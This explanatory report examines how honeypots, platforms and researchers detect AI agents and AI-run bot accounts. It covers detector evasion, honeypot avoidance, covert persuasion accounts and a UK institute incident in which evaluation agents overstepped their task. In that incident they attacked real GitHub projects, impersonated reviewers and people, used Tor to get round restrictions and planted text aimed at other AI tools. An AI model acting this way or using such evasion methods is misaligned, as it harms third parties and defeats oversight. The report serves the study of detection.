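The SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer-supported service that monitors attacks, published a note titled *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026). Stevens writes that his honeypot logs contained many requests to different language models, all asking that question. Whoever sent them was looking for models open to anyone, to use them and not necessarily to break into them. A simple script can do this without using a language model itself, by sending the question to thousands of addresses and checking each reply for the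 number 50.

Such searches are common because many AI servers are exposed. Infobae cites a count by SentinelLabs and Censys of 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the monitoring firm GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions against exposed AI systems and divided the sessions into two large scouting campaigns. Tens of thousands of sessions can therefore come from very few parties running scripts.

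To find an agent in such a log, an investigator has to read the contents of each request. A lone trivia question suggests a script, while long instructions with a list of tools and a record of earlier steps suggest a harness requesting its next action. Even that doesn't prove the visitor is an attacker. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, a summary of a SANS diary entry of 31 August 2026, describes a decoy that somebody had added to a service offering "free" access to language models. The decoy received a real coding agent's session, including file contents and the history of its work. The agent's user had probably never heard of the decoy. The rule that a honeypot has no legitimate visitors can therefore fail when the honeypot imitates a model, because resellers may send other people's agents to it.

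### Agents that never meet the trap

A trap can record only agents that attack the kind of system it imitates. Palisade's decoys were built to attract SSH logins, and Symantec's could attract only agents looking for a model they could use without paying. An agent with a paid account, or with an open-weight model on its operator's own machine, has no reason to visit Symantec's decoys, and neither company's decoys would attract an agent that edits wiki pages or emails newsrooms. Reworr and Volkov also point out that attackers often use AI for narrower jobs, such as finding flaws in software. If a person then exploits the flaw by hand or with a script, there is no agent for a trap to record.

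Traps can miss even agents that do break into computers, because each trap covers only some addresses. Palisade used ten, while Amazon's MadPot network has tens of thousands of sensors, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. Attackers also don't choose addresses at random. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes an agent that received orders over the messaging service Telegram and then worked alone. It looked for servers running one program, found 84, and judged only one potentially vulnerable. It then moved to another program with far more exposed servers. A decoy that imitated any other program would have recorded nothing. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks discovered this agent without a trap, after the agent misconfigured one of the attacker's own file servers and exposed the logs.

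Some agents may recognise a decoy and leave. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and in 19% when they did not. Palisade's trap was based on an open-source honeypot, although the researchers had changed its default users and outputs to make it more convincing. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which all 120 professional human testers on a network interacted extensively with its decoys, even when warned that they were there. Avoidance could spread faster among agents than among people, because once somebody adds a honeypot check to a popular harness, everyone who uses that harness has it.

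Mittelsteadt and colleagues also suggest using traps to look for agents outside human control. Such an agent would need computing power, access keys or money, so decoys that appear to offer these might give early warning of it. They call the idea speculative, and the Symantec case shows that such decoys can also attract criminal tools looking for much the same things. The decoy in that case offered computing power, and it attracted a criminal tool equipped to find more open models and stolen keys, so that each theft could supply resources for the next. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe telling such tools from operatorless agents as an unsolved problem. Captured instructions may not solve it, because an agent whose operator has abandoned it could go on sending the instructions it started with.

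## How well do social media platforms detect AI-run accounts?

A social media platform has far more data about its accounts than an ordinary website has about its visitors. It can follow an account for years, from sign-up onward, and compare it with millions of others. Long before language models could hold a conversation, platforms and researchers used such records to look for social bots, which are accounts that software partly or wholly controls.

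Outsiders can't directly measure how well platforms detect accounts run by language models. The public evidence comes from a few botnets (networks of bots under common control) that researchers happened to find, from simulated campaigns, and from the platforms' own statements. This evidence suggests that platforms catch some AI-run networks and that AI-run accounts are easy to miss when judged one at a time, but nobody can say how many remain undetected.

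### What platforms look for

A platform can record the email address or phone number behind each account, the IP address it connects from and details of the device. Two hundred supposedly unrelated accounts on one phone look suspicious whatever they post. A language model doesn't help an operator much in avoiding this kind of detection, because the operator still has to pay for phone numbers, connections and devices that can't be linked to one another. Agents can, however, save the operator the work of signing up. Outside researchers can do little to test this method, since only the platform holds most of these records.

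Other signs are visible on the account itself, such as its age, its followers, how often it posts and its profile picture. Ruhr University Bochum's *How Common Are Fake Profile Pictures on Twitter?* (2024) reports that 0.052% of almost 15 million accounts on Twitter, now called X, used an AI-generated picture of a person, which is fewer than 8,000 accounts. This figure doesn't measure how many accounts were bots, since real people may also use generated portraits and bots may use stolen photographs.

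Earlier bots often gave themselves away. They typically lacked realistic personas, convincing posts and natural conversation, as Yang and Menczer (2023) point out in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. A language model easily supplies all three, so fluent small talk is no longer much evidence that a person runs an account.

Text classifiers, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text, are a possible replacement, but social media posts are short and informal, so they give a classifier little evidence. *When Detection Fails* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on examples of the desired kind of text) is a cheap and fairly simple method that can produce posts that are "virtually undetectable in a real-world scenario". The researchers reached this result without trying techniques designed specifically to evade detectors. They expect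 detectors to perform better on platforms with longer posts, such as Reddit, and recommend combining text with information about the account and its network.

The remaining method looks for coordination, such as many accounts posting the same link or the same sentence within minutes. It was effective before language models because making accounts and messages look different took work. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* compared campaigns from several continents in which paid or directed participants posed as ordinary supporters, and found very similar patterns in all of them. Its explanation is that participants without real enthusiasm for the cause put little time into making their accounts distinct. With a language model, an operator can produce a hundred different personas and a hundred wordings of the same message with little effort.

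### The fox8 botnet

In 2023 Yang and Menczer of Indiana University documented a Twitter botnet that appeared to use ChatGPT. They searched for refusals that bots had posted by mistake. ChatGPT refuses requests that break its developer's rules, often with a standard sentence that begins "as an AI language model", and a bot that posts whatever the model returns will post the refusal too.

The researchers searched for that phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people posting or sharing ChatGPT's output and the other 24 were probably bots. Some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. The researchers then collected every account that linked to any of the three, which gave them the 1,140 accounts of the "fox8" botnet.

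The websites looked like news outlets, but they took all their articles from established media and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The three domains shared an IP address and had registration dates within two days of each other in February 2023. The bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They posted selfies taken from other sites and a plausible mix of original tweets, replies and retweets. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, so a rule that distrusts new accounts would have missed them.

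The bots' connections to each other were less convincing. Each bot followed about 13 others in the botnet, with much less variation than the researchers would expect among people. Any two fox8 bots were also about twelve times as likely to have a reply between them as any two of the other accounts that had posted the telltale phrase, most of which seemed to belong to people interested in AI.

Botometer, a bot detector that Yang had helped to develop, missed nearly all of the fox8 bots when the threshold was set at 2.5 on its scale of 0 to 5. It rates accounts using more than 1,000 features, including their profiles, posts and networks. The version tested was older than ChatGPT, so it had not been trained on bots of this kind. Yang and Menczer add that even human experts could not easily identify these accounts when looking at them one at a time.

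### What the text detectors did with the same accounts

Yang and Menczer also tried two programs built to recognise AI-written text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave all the bots' tweets a near-zero probability of being AI-written, including the refusals, which are the tweets most certain to have come from a language model. OpenAI's own detector did no better when the researchers joined each bot's tweets into one text, but it showed some promise when they averaged the scores of each account's individual tweets. The bots averaged 57.7 out of 100, and a comparison group of people averaged 48.6. The best threshold for separating the two groups gave an F1 score of 0.84.

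This test used equal numbers of bots and people, unlike Twitter as a whole. When the researchers applied the same threshold to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, it labelled 815 (41%) as bots. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had scored highly because they had only one or two very short tweets to judge; "Thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60.

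The detector looked useful in the first test but was useless in the second because so few of the random accounts were AI-run. If 1% of them had been AI-run and the detector had caught them all, about 20 of its 815 flags would have been correct. A platform that suspended every flagged account would then have suspended about 40 people for each bot.

These detectors are more than three years old, so their scores should not be applied to current ones. But newer classifiers still face the problem of short posts, and the models that write the posts have also improved.

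### Only the careless were caught

The fox8 accounts were visible because their operator had not filtered out the refusals. Yang and Menczer therefore call the botnet "likely the tip of the iceberg" and note that a simple keyword filter would have hidden it. An operator can also use an open-weight model with no safety training, which would probably produce few refusals.

The selection may have led Yang and Menczer to undercount fox8 itself. They count 7,972 accounts that posted the phrase but were not in the botnet. Adding the 1,140 bots gives exactly the 9,112 accounts from their original search, which means every bot in their data had posted the phrase at least once. The search would have missed accounts in the same network that linked to the same websites but never posted a refusal, so 1,140 is best read as a minimum.

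The hand-checked sample of 100 suggests that about 24% of the 9,112 accounts were bots. That would be about 2,200 bots, roughly a thousand more than fox8 contained. The estimate is rough, but fox8 was probably not the only careless operation on Twitter that winter.

Researchers have repeatedly relied on posts that accidentally reveal the use of AI. Before the 2024 US election, the researcher Elise Thomas found several dozen accounts on X that used generative AI to support Donald Trump. According to DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024), she first noticed their general style, then confirmed her suspicions from posts containing "refusals and confessions". A Clemson University report on *digital yard signs* describes a larger network from that election, with at least 686 accounts and more than 130,000 posts. According to the report, few large campaigns of AI-run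 propaganda accounts had been identified and studied thoroughly, although users often reported encountering such accounts. The campaigns could have been rare, users could often have been mistaken, or researchers could have found only the campaigns that were easiest to detect.

Refusal messages are therefore good evidence that an account is AI-run, but their absence is almost no evidence that it isn't. A search that finds none in 2026 may only mean that operators have learned to filter them out.

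### AI-written posts from human accounts

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not identify AI-run accounts, because people post such text too. Three quarters of the accounts that Yang and Menczer checked by hand appeared to belong to people, even though they had posted a chatbot's most recognisable sentence. Some of those people were presumably sharing it as a joke or a curiosity. Other people use a model to translate a post, correct its grammar or write it from notes, and then post it themselves.

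AI-generated text has become common enough to show up in platform-wide measurements. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) tracked the share of posts on several platforms that a detector attributed to AI. The share was stable until December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and then rose sharply. On the publishing site Medium, it was highest for topics such as technology and software development, which the researchers take as a sign that technical people adopted the tools sooner. Bots could account for some of the rise, but this pattern looks more like people adopting a new writing aid.

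Text classifiers can also miss AI-run accounts. Retweets and quotes made up 38% of the fox8 bots' activity, and a retweet contains somebody else's words. An agent could run an account that likes, follows and shares without writing anything for a classifier to examine.

The fox8 accounts also may not have been agents in the sense used here. Yang and Menczer think preset rules determined what kind of action each account took and how often, and that ChatGPT wrote only the text. An LLM agent also chooses the actions, but a reader who sees only the replies cannot tell which kind of account wrote them.

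### From single messages to campaigns

Single posts are hard to judge, so some researchers look for patterns across many of them. In *Lost in Transformation*, an early attempt, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues address campaigns whose messages no longer resemble one another closely enough for simple similarity measures to detect them. Their results suggest that a classifier too unreliable to judge one message can still reveal a campaign if a lot of artificial content appears at the same time.

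*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, PLOS ONE, November 2026) develops this idea. Grimme used a GPT model to write messages and inserted them into streams of real ones, so that he knew which were which. He then compared several detectors on single messages. The strongest was based on RoBERTa, a language model commonly trained to sort text into categories. He then combined the detector's judgements in three ways: by time, by user and by topic. In the synthetic campaigns, this recovered clear patterns.

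A made-up example shows why combining weak judgements can work. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written messages and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. A flag on one message is weak evidence if most messages are human. But if a topic attracts 200 messages an hour and people write all of them, the detector would flag about 20, and chance would seldom push that above 30. If a campaign wrote 60 of the 200, the detector would flag about 62. An analyst would see that something had changed in that hour but couldn't say with confidence which messages were AI-written.

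The calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are spread evenly, but they may not be. After a football result or on a religious holiday, thousands of real people can post short, similar messages. If the detector tends to flag posts like "amen", it will wrongly report a burst of artificial content. Grouping posts by user helps distinguish a person who posts one "amen" from an account that posts suspicious messages all week on a topic that has only just emerged.

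When Grimme applied the method to data from the 2024 US presidential election, he found increasing amounts of AI-generated content, as well as coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic test, where he knew which messages were artificial, because nobody knows that for the election data. The growth in AI-written text could come partly from ordinary supporters who had started using chatbots. The coordination is harder to explain that way, but campaign volunteers also coordinate, and the method cannot establish whether a person was in charge of each account.

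### Coordination when every account writes its own text

*TeleTwin* (2026) examines how much coordination remains visible once operators use language models. It simulates political discussion on the messaging service Telegram during a crisis. The researchers generated artificial campaigns and tested which signals would reveal them. They made three versions of each campaign, with different channels and newly written text, and the results hardly varied between versions.

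They report results as AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen real case than to a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Signal | Where it works | Where it weakens or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect if channels copy and paste | AUC 0.36–0.53 once each channel posts its own paraphrase |
| Posting at the same time | AUC 0.95–0.97 if posts come close together | Operator staggers the posts |
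| Shared link | Perfect if the posts carry the same link | Uninformative without a link |
| Overlapping wording | AUC 0.86–0.93 after paraphrase, for stories with distinctive names | AUC 0.74–0.80 for generic stories, 0.63 for small campaigns |
| Similar meaning | Works after paraphrase, even if half the channels write in Russian | Campaigns that post slowly |

An operator with a language model can remove the first three signals without extra effort, which is a problem for a common way of looking for botnets. Menczer's team is still looking for shared behaviour, according to Deutschlandfunk's 2026 German radio report *Warum der Kampf gegen Desinformation und Lügen im Netz so schwierig ist*, reasoning that the bots in a campaign have a common goal whichever AI model they use. The report gives the example of about 30 accounts that share the same link to a dubious news site within a short time.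 Such a link would have exposed fox8, but an operator who only wants to spread an opinion can leave it out.

Menczer's reasoning still holds in a weaker form. If a hundred accounts are to persuade people of the same thing, their posts must have something in common, and comparing the posts' meanings reveals this when comparing their words does not. The operator can respond by having each account post the message less often, among harmless remarks about other subjects. Each account then has less influence, but accounts are cheap, so the operator can compensate by running more of them. More accounts need more phone numbers, devices and connections, which leave more evidence in the platform's own records. This may be the platforms' best chance of detecting such accounts, although no public test shows how well it works.

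A platform could lower its threshold to catch slow campaigns, but *TeleTwin* warns that such a detector would disproportionately flag particular political communities. Real activists also repeat a message for weeks, in similar terms and often at an organiser's request. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, describing a study of coordinated manipulation, likewise says that repeatedly sharing similar content at the same time does not prove an intent to manipulate. Lowering the threshold may therefore lead platforms to suspend real users wrongly, especially in those communities.

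### Swarms and the operations of 2026

The accounts in fox8 probably followed fixed rules. A group of agents could instead divide up the work, watch how people respond and change what it posts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that such agents, by adapting to imitate human social behaviour, could manipulate beliefs across whole populations. The paper is a preprint of an article that *Science* published in January 2026. Its many co-authors include Menczer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

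The paper describes this threat as "emerging" and its impact as not predetermined. Its argument is about what the technology makes possible, and it gives no estimate of how many swarms are already active. That number remains unknown. An adaptive swarm would also be better than fox8 at evading the methods researchers have used to find botnets so far.

Reports of real operations that used agents had appeared by September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into campaigns linked to Iran, China and Israel. Their operators combined openly available Chinese models with hundreds of agents, which created fake accounts, published posts and coordinated activity on platforms including Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. US officials and security researchers said that the Iranian and Chinese campaigns had state backing and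 that private companies were behind two Israeli ones.

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, posted memes and criticism of Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. They were active during the first half of the year and had nearly 80,000 followers. That count suggests the accounts stayed up long enough to gather an audience, but it doesn't show how many of the followers were real or how many people the posts persuaded. Officials gave fewer details about the Chinese campaign, which they said had experimented with the same approach.

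One of the Israeli campaigns is more useful for judging detection because its operator has admitted to it. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to control thousands of accounts that replied to posts about Israel's coming election. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the operation was a safety experiment to learn how people might abuse poorly protected models, and acknowledged that the company should have told the platforms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it had detected and removed most of the accounts linked to the operation.

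The admission establishes who ran the agents, which is usually the hardest thing to determine. The motive remains uncertain, because a company caught running fake accounts during an election has an obvious interest in calling them an experiment. The reports also describe human involvement as limited, which is a weaker claim than saying nobody reviewed what the agents did.

Meta's statement is the clearest sign in any of these cases that a platform can catch a large network run by agents, but it lacks the details needed to judge how good the result was. Removing most of the accounts within an hour would be impressive, but removing them after months, or after a tip from outside, would be much weaker evidence that Meta's detectors work well. The meaning of "most" also depends on the total Meta used. If Meta counted only the accounts it had connected to the operation, any others would be missing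 from both the number removed and the total. IntelEye should know how many accounts it created. If it published the full list with the date each account disappeared, outsiders could calculate the platforms' sensitivity for this one operation.

### Why removal counts don't answer the question

The number of fake accounts a platform removes doesn't show what share of them it detects. A platform that removes a million in three months has found nearly all of them if there were 1.1 million, but only a tenth if there were ten million. A rise to two million removals in the next three months could mean that the detectors had improved, that twice as many bots had arrived, or that the platform had started counting accounts it blocks at sign-up.

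Such totals also combine different kinds of fake account, including those used by a person to impersonate somebody, by a simple script to send spam, or by an AI agent. Unless the platform counts these separately, the total doesn't show how many accounts AI agents were running. Platforms will also have removed some genuine users' accounts by mistake, and they can easily raise their counts by lowering their standard of proof.

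To estimate how many bots a platform misses, researchers need accounts they know to be bots. They can plant their own, or they can take a random sample of accounts and investigate each one closely, as Yang and Menczer did with their highest-scoring accounts. The second method takes a lot of work and depends on access to the data.

That access has worsened. The fox8 study used Twitter's API, which lets programs request data in bulk, to search months of old tweets and download the bots' recent posts and follower lists. Twitter then ended free access for researchers, and Yang and Menczer warned that it might become impossible to repeat their analysis or find new botnets of this kind. In 2026, Deutschlandfunk still lists missing data access as an obstacle, and Baoning Gong, a researcher who contributed to the study described by the Weizenbaum Institute, says that Meta and Reddit provide far less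 of the relevant data. She adds that researchers can only analyse campaigns that somebody has detected, and that many remain undetected.

Poor access to platform data most hinders the search for coordinated accounts, which looks like the most promising way to detect accounts run by language models. Anyone can read a suspicious account's posts in a browser, but to discover that the account belongs to a group, a researcher has to compare it with thousands of others, including ordinary accounts as a baseline. Without bulk data, outside researchers can find only the conspicuous cases, and only the platforms can evaluate how well their detectors work.

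## What happened when researchers released AI agents of their own?

Researchers who can't see a platform's records can still get ground truth by releasing their own agents. If they release 100 agents and the platform removes 30, it detects about 30% of agents of that kind. The researchers can also follow the 70 that remain.

Releasing agents does not give a false positive rate, because measuring one requires accounts known to belong to people. A platform also tends to catch or miss together the accounts that one team sets up in the same way. If it notices that 100 accounts share a network connection, it may remove them all at once, and the resulting sensitivity of 100% would reveal little about how well it detects agents on separate connections.

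### Eight platforms and a post that said "test"

In the summer of 2024, a group at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana ran a small test of whether eight large platforms would stop a bot connected to a language model (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024, *Social Media Bot Policies*). They created the accounts by hand, so they did not have to automate CAPTCHAs and email checks. A script then used Selenium, a program that controls a web browser, to log in, open the posting form and enter text or an image from OpenAI's models GPT-4o and DALL·E 3. For ethical and legal reasons, the bots did not interact with anyone, and the posts contained little more than the word "test". The researchers checked regularly until 31 July whether the platforms had acted.

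| Platform | Result |
|---|---|
| X | Took no action, although X bans automation that bypasses its API |
| LinkedIn | Bot posted on the first attempt, although LinkedIn bans bots |
| Mastodon | Moderators took no action, although the bot did not declare itself as the rules require |
| Reddit | Bot posted in a private forum that the researchers had created, where it broke no rule |
| TikTok | Showed many CAPTCHAs until the researchers spaced out the logins; did not label the AI-made video |
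| Facebook | Suspended three accounts as fake; the fourth posted undetected |
| Instagram | Suspended three accounts as fake; the fourth posted undetected |
| Threads | Access ended with each Instagram suspension; the fourth account posted after one phone check |

Facebook and Instagram each caught three accounts out of four, so the paper's summary, that all the platforms failed to detect and prevent the bots, is too harsh on Meta. But it fairly describes what an operator can achieve. If a platform catches three quarters of new accounts, an operator needs four attempts on average for each account that survives, and each attempt takes a new email address and a few minutes. The researchers estimate that a malicious operator could repeat their procedure about a hundred times with a few hours' work.

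Even the three suspensions out of four may overstate how well Meta would do against a more careful operator. Radivojevic and colleagues suspect that Meta's systems reacted to their repeated logins while they were testing the script, and perhaps to the missing profile pictures. An operator who already had a working script and added profile pictures would have avoided both problems.

A fixed script chose the bots' every action, so they were not LLM agents. The model supplied only the word "test", which looks the same to a platform as if a person had typed it. The experiment therefore measured whether platforms notice an automated browser. A single harmless post also gave the platforms little to notice and little reason to act.

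### Thirty bots and thirty-six people

The same group had already tested whether people recognise AI-run accounts. In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) had bots and 36 people discuss politics on their own copy of Mastodon, a social network that anyone can host. They wrote 10 personas and ran each on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, which made 30 bots. According to the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, the experiment had three four-day rounds, each with a different model, and after each round the people said which accounts they thought were bots.

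They were right 42% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. The choice of persona made much more difference than the choice of model. Paul Brenner, the senior researcher, had expected Llama 2, an open-weight model, to be less convincing because it is smaller. But in casual conversation, people could hardly tell it from the other models.

The task was unusually hard because the human participants also received personas, written in the same way as the bots' instructions, and had to stay in character. Some of the small personal details that normally distinguish people from bots were therefore probably missing. But the participants also had an advantage they would not have in ordinary life, because they knew that there were bots among them and were looking for them.

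In a larger follow-up, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed posts from these discussions to 1,095 people who had not taken part in them. Each participant saw two threads, with the first five replies in each, and clicked on the replies that seemed to come from bots. Accuracy was again 42%.

That accuracy figure may understate how well people can spot bots. The researchers counted every reply that a participant did not click as a judgement of "human", so anyone who hurried through the survey without clicking was scored as missing every bot. Bots had written 85% of the replies in the original discussions, so if the threads in the survey had a similar mix, missed bots would have lowered the accuracy a lot.

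Radivojevic and colleagues report a false negative rate (bots taken for people) of 49%. This must be a share of all answers, not of the bot posts alone. Participants called most replies human, so if they had also caught 51% of the bots, they would have been right more than half the time, which they were not. On that reading, participants recognised fewer than half of the bot posts, whatever the mix of posts they saw.

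The number of perfect scores also suggests that people were close to guessing. Fifty-four participants classified every reply correctly in one of their two threads, and two did so in both. If all 1,095 had tossed a coin for each reply, about 66 would have got one thread right and about one would have got both.

These results also matter for detection software, because researchers often train it on accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans. If the labels are wrong, the software learns the mistakes, which some researchers call the "ground-truth label problem". Human error is also a reason for caution about studies of real botnets that rely on checking a sample of accounts by hand, although specialists who can see an account's whole history have much more evidence than survey participants reading five replies.

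Recognition may be a little easier when people can read a whole discussion by one kind of author. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), researchers generated complete Reddit-style discussions, and participants failed to identify the human discussion in 39% of cases. Longer discussions did not make the task significantly easier. Participants who noticed a difference said the artificial discussions were too polite and formal and contained no slang or swearing. An operator can try to correct this by changing the model's instructions.

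### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known experiment on a live platform took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used undeclared accounts there to test how well a language model could change people's minds. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the false identities that some of the accounts used.

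The researchers supervised the accounts. In a message to the forum's moderators, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they wrote that they had composed none of the comments but had checked each one for harmful content. A person who reads every comment can remove a refusal or an obvious blunder before anyone else sees it, and researchers found the fox8 botnet through accidental refusals. An agent whose comments nobody checked might therefore have been detected sooner.

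Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts (62%), according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a forum copy of the 404 Media article. A shadowbanned user can keep posting, but other people no longer see the posts. If each account had been an independent trial, a sample of 34 would put the true detection rate between about 45% and 76%. One team set up all the accounts, so the real uncertainty is greater.

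heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that the group told the forum it had created 13 accounts, not 34. Subtracting the 21 accounts that Reddit caught from 34 leaves 13, so the group had probably listed only the accounts that survived. Anyone who worked from that list would conclude that Reddit had caught none of the group's accounts before the experiment became public. Researchers have to publish both the accounts they lost and those they kept so that others can calculate a detector's sensitivity.

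Reddit's spam filters can react to a new account that comments too often or has no history, and they might have treated a person with the same habits the same way, so the 62% does not measure Reddit's sensitivity to AI. The word "eventually" also does not specify how long each account lasted. An account hidden after two comments counts the same in the total as one hidden after two months, although the second reached far more readers.

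The filters also failed to expose the operation. They hid 21 accounts but apparently left the other 13 active, even though one team ran them all. Ho (2025) reports that the moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers wrote to them "as part of a disclosure step" in the study. Reddit's chief legal officer said that neither the company nor the moderators had known about it beforehand, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned all the accounts, but because it did so after the disclosure, the bans aren't evidence that it had detected the operation.

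It is less clear whether the forum's users noticed anything. If some did become suspicious, their suspicions did not lead the moderators to the experiment in four months. Users may also have kept doubts to themselves, since the forum has extensive civility rules and calling someone a bot can sound like an insult. The lack of a public alarm therefore suggests only that readers did not uncover a network of AI-run accounts on a busy, well-moderated forum. Some may still have doubted that a person wrote the comments.

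The researchers had experimented on people without their consent, and after protests they withdrew their preliminary paper, so the findings did not go through the usual review. They did release comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later study by other researchers, analyses 1,532 of them. That is about 250 fewer than The Decoder's total, so the study does not cover everything the accounts posted.

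Reddit's threat of legal action will also discourage others from repeating the test in secret. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first, but a platform that knows a test is coming may watch more closely than usual. To avoid this, a few senior people at the platform could approve the test without telling the team that looks for bots, as companies do when they hire someone to test their security. The forum's users would still need a way to consent.

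### A declared agent on YouTube

*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a smaller test that avoided the deception. Its agent fact-checked YouTube videos and argued with viewers in the comments, using an account whose description openly called it an AI. YouTube removed many of its first comments, probably as spam. The researchers suspected that the removals were triggered by links in the comments or by the open admission that a bot had written them.

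The researchers then left out the links and waited several hours between posts, after which more comments appeared. The account still presented itself as an AI, so that admission alone probably had not triggered the removals. The researchers changed the links and the pace at the same time, so they could not tell which mattered more.

Some viewers replied to the comments and agreed with them. One wrote "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and did not engage further. Although the account was honestly labeled as an AI, the filter seems to have been triggered more by its behavior than by its being an AI. If that is typical, an undeclared agent that posts slowly and without links would easily get past this kind of filter.

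### The UK institute's 122 runs

The agents in these experiments did roughly what their creators had planned. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released agents onto the open internet and lost track of what some of them were doing. Because the Institute operated the agents and kept full records of every run, the release serves as an unintended test of detection.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation of hacking skills. The task was to solve challenges in a cyber range, a simulated network with a protected piece of data hidden inside. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. It isolated the agents from its other systems but gave them internet access to download tools, so they could reach the outside world without having to escape. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking, to measure the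 most that the models could do.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. The Institute counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for anything connected with its task and found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It proposed a change that contained malicious code. When people objected, it used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. It also used invented names to write to the project's maintainers, and left text meant to make other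 AI coding tools run harmful commands. In another case, an agent left public messages and login details that agents in later runs found and used.

### Who noticed the agents, and when

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. The Institute discovered them on the morning of 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. The Institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It then used software to search the records of every run and had experts read them, which led to the figure of 19.

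The operator was better placed than anyone to notice, but it took up to three days and did so only because of an unusual type of traffic. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation while it ran. An agent that had reached GitHub in the ordinary way might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI is now checking its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

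Outsiders reacted before the Institute did. In the technical report's timeline, reproduced in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the longest sequence of events lasted 34.5 hours. During that time, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware. A maintainer refused to accept the code. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that GitHub also suspended the agents' accounts, and that an agent then posed as a person to appeal. The agents were therefore still running after the suspension, so GitHub had probably acted before the Institute told it about the incident.

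The warning that Willison quotes was about malware and did not mention AI. The person who gave it did not need to know what was behind the account, because malicious code is equally dangerous whoever wrote it. This is good for security, but it makes agents harder to count. If the operator had said nothing about the agent, the episode would probably look in the public record like a clumsy attack by a person with two accounts.

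### Why the agents misbehaved

The Institute warns against treating its figures as a rate for agents in general, and several features of the test support the warning. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem unsolvable within the permitted scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and with the classifiers switched off, they had fewer safeguards than the public versions. These conditions don't fully explain the results, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

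Anthropic found a much lower rate when it reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations. In three incidents, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). That is about one run in 47,000, compared with one in 12 at the Institute. The rates differ because Anthropic's test environments were supposed to be sealed, so most of its agents had no chance to reach anyone, and because Anthropic counted only successful intrusions, while the Institute also counted failed attempts.

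It is also unclear whether the agents' output reflected a belief that they were in an exercise. Herald Business quotes text in which Mythos 5 first treated the internet as a possible simulation, later concluded that GitHub was probably real, and continued the attack. The Institute calls its findings on this point mixed. If a model attacks more readily when its surroundings look like a game, the tests overstate how readily it would attack in ordinary use. They could also understate this if models behave more carefully when their surroundings look like a test.

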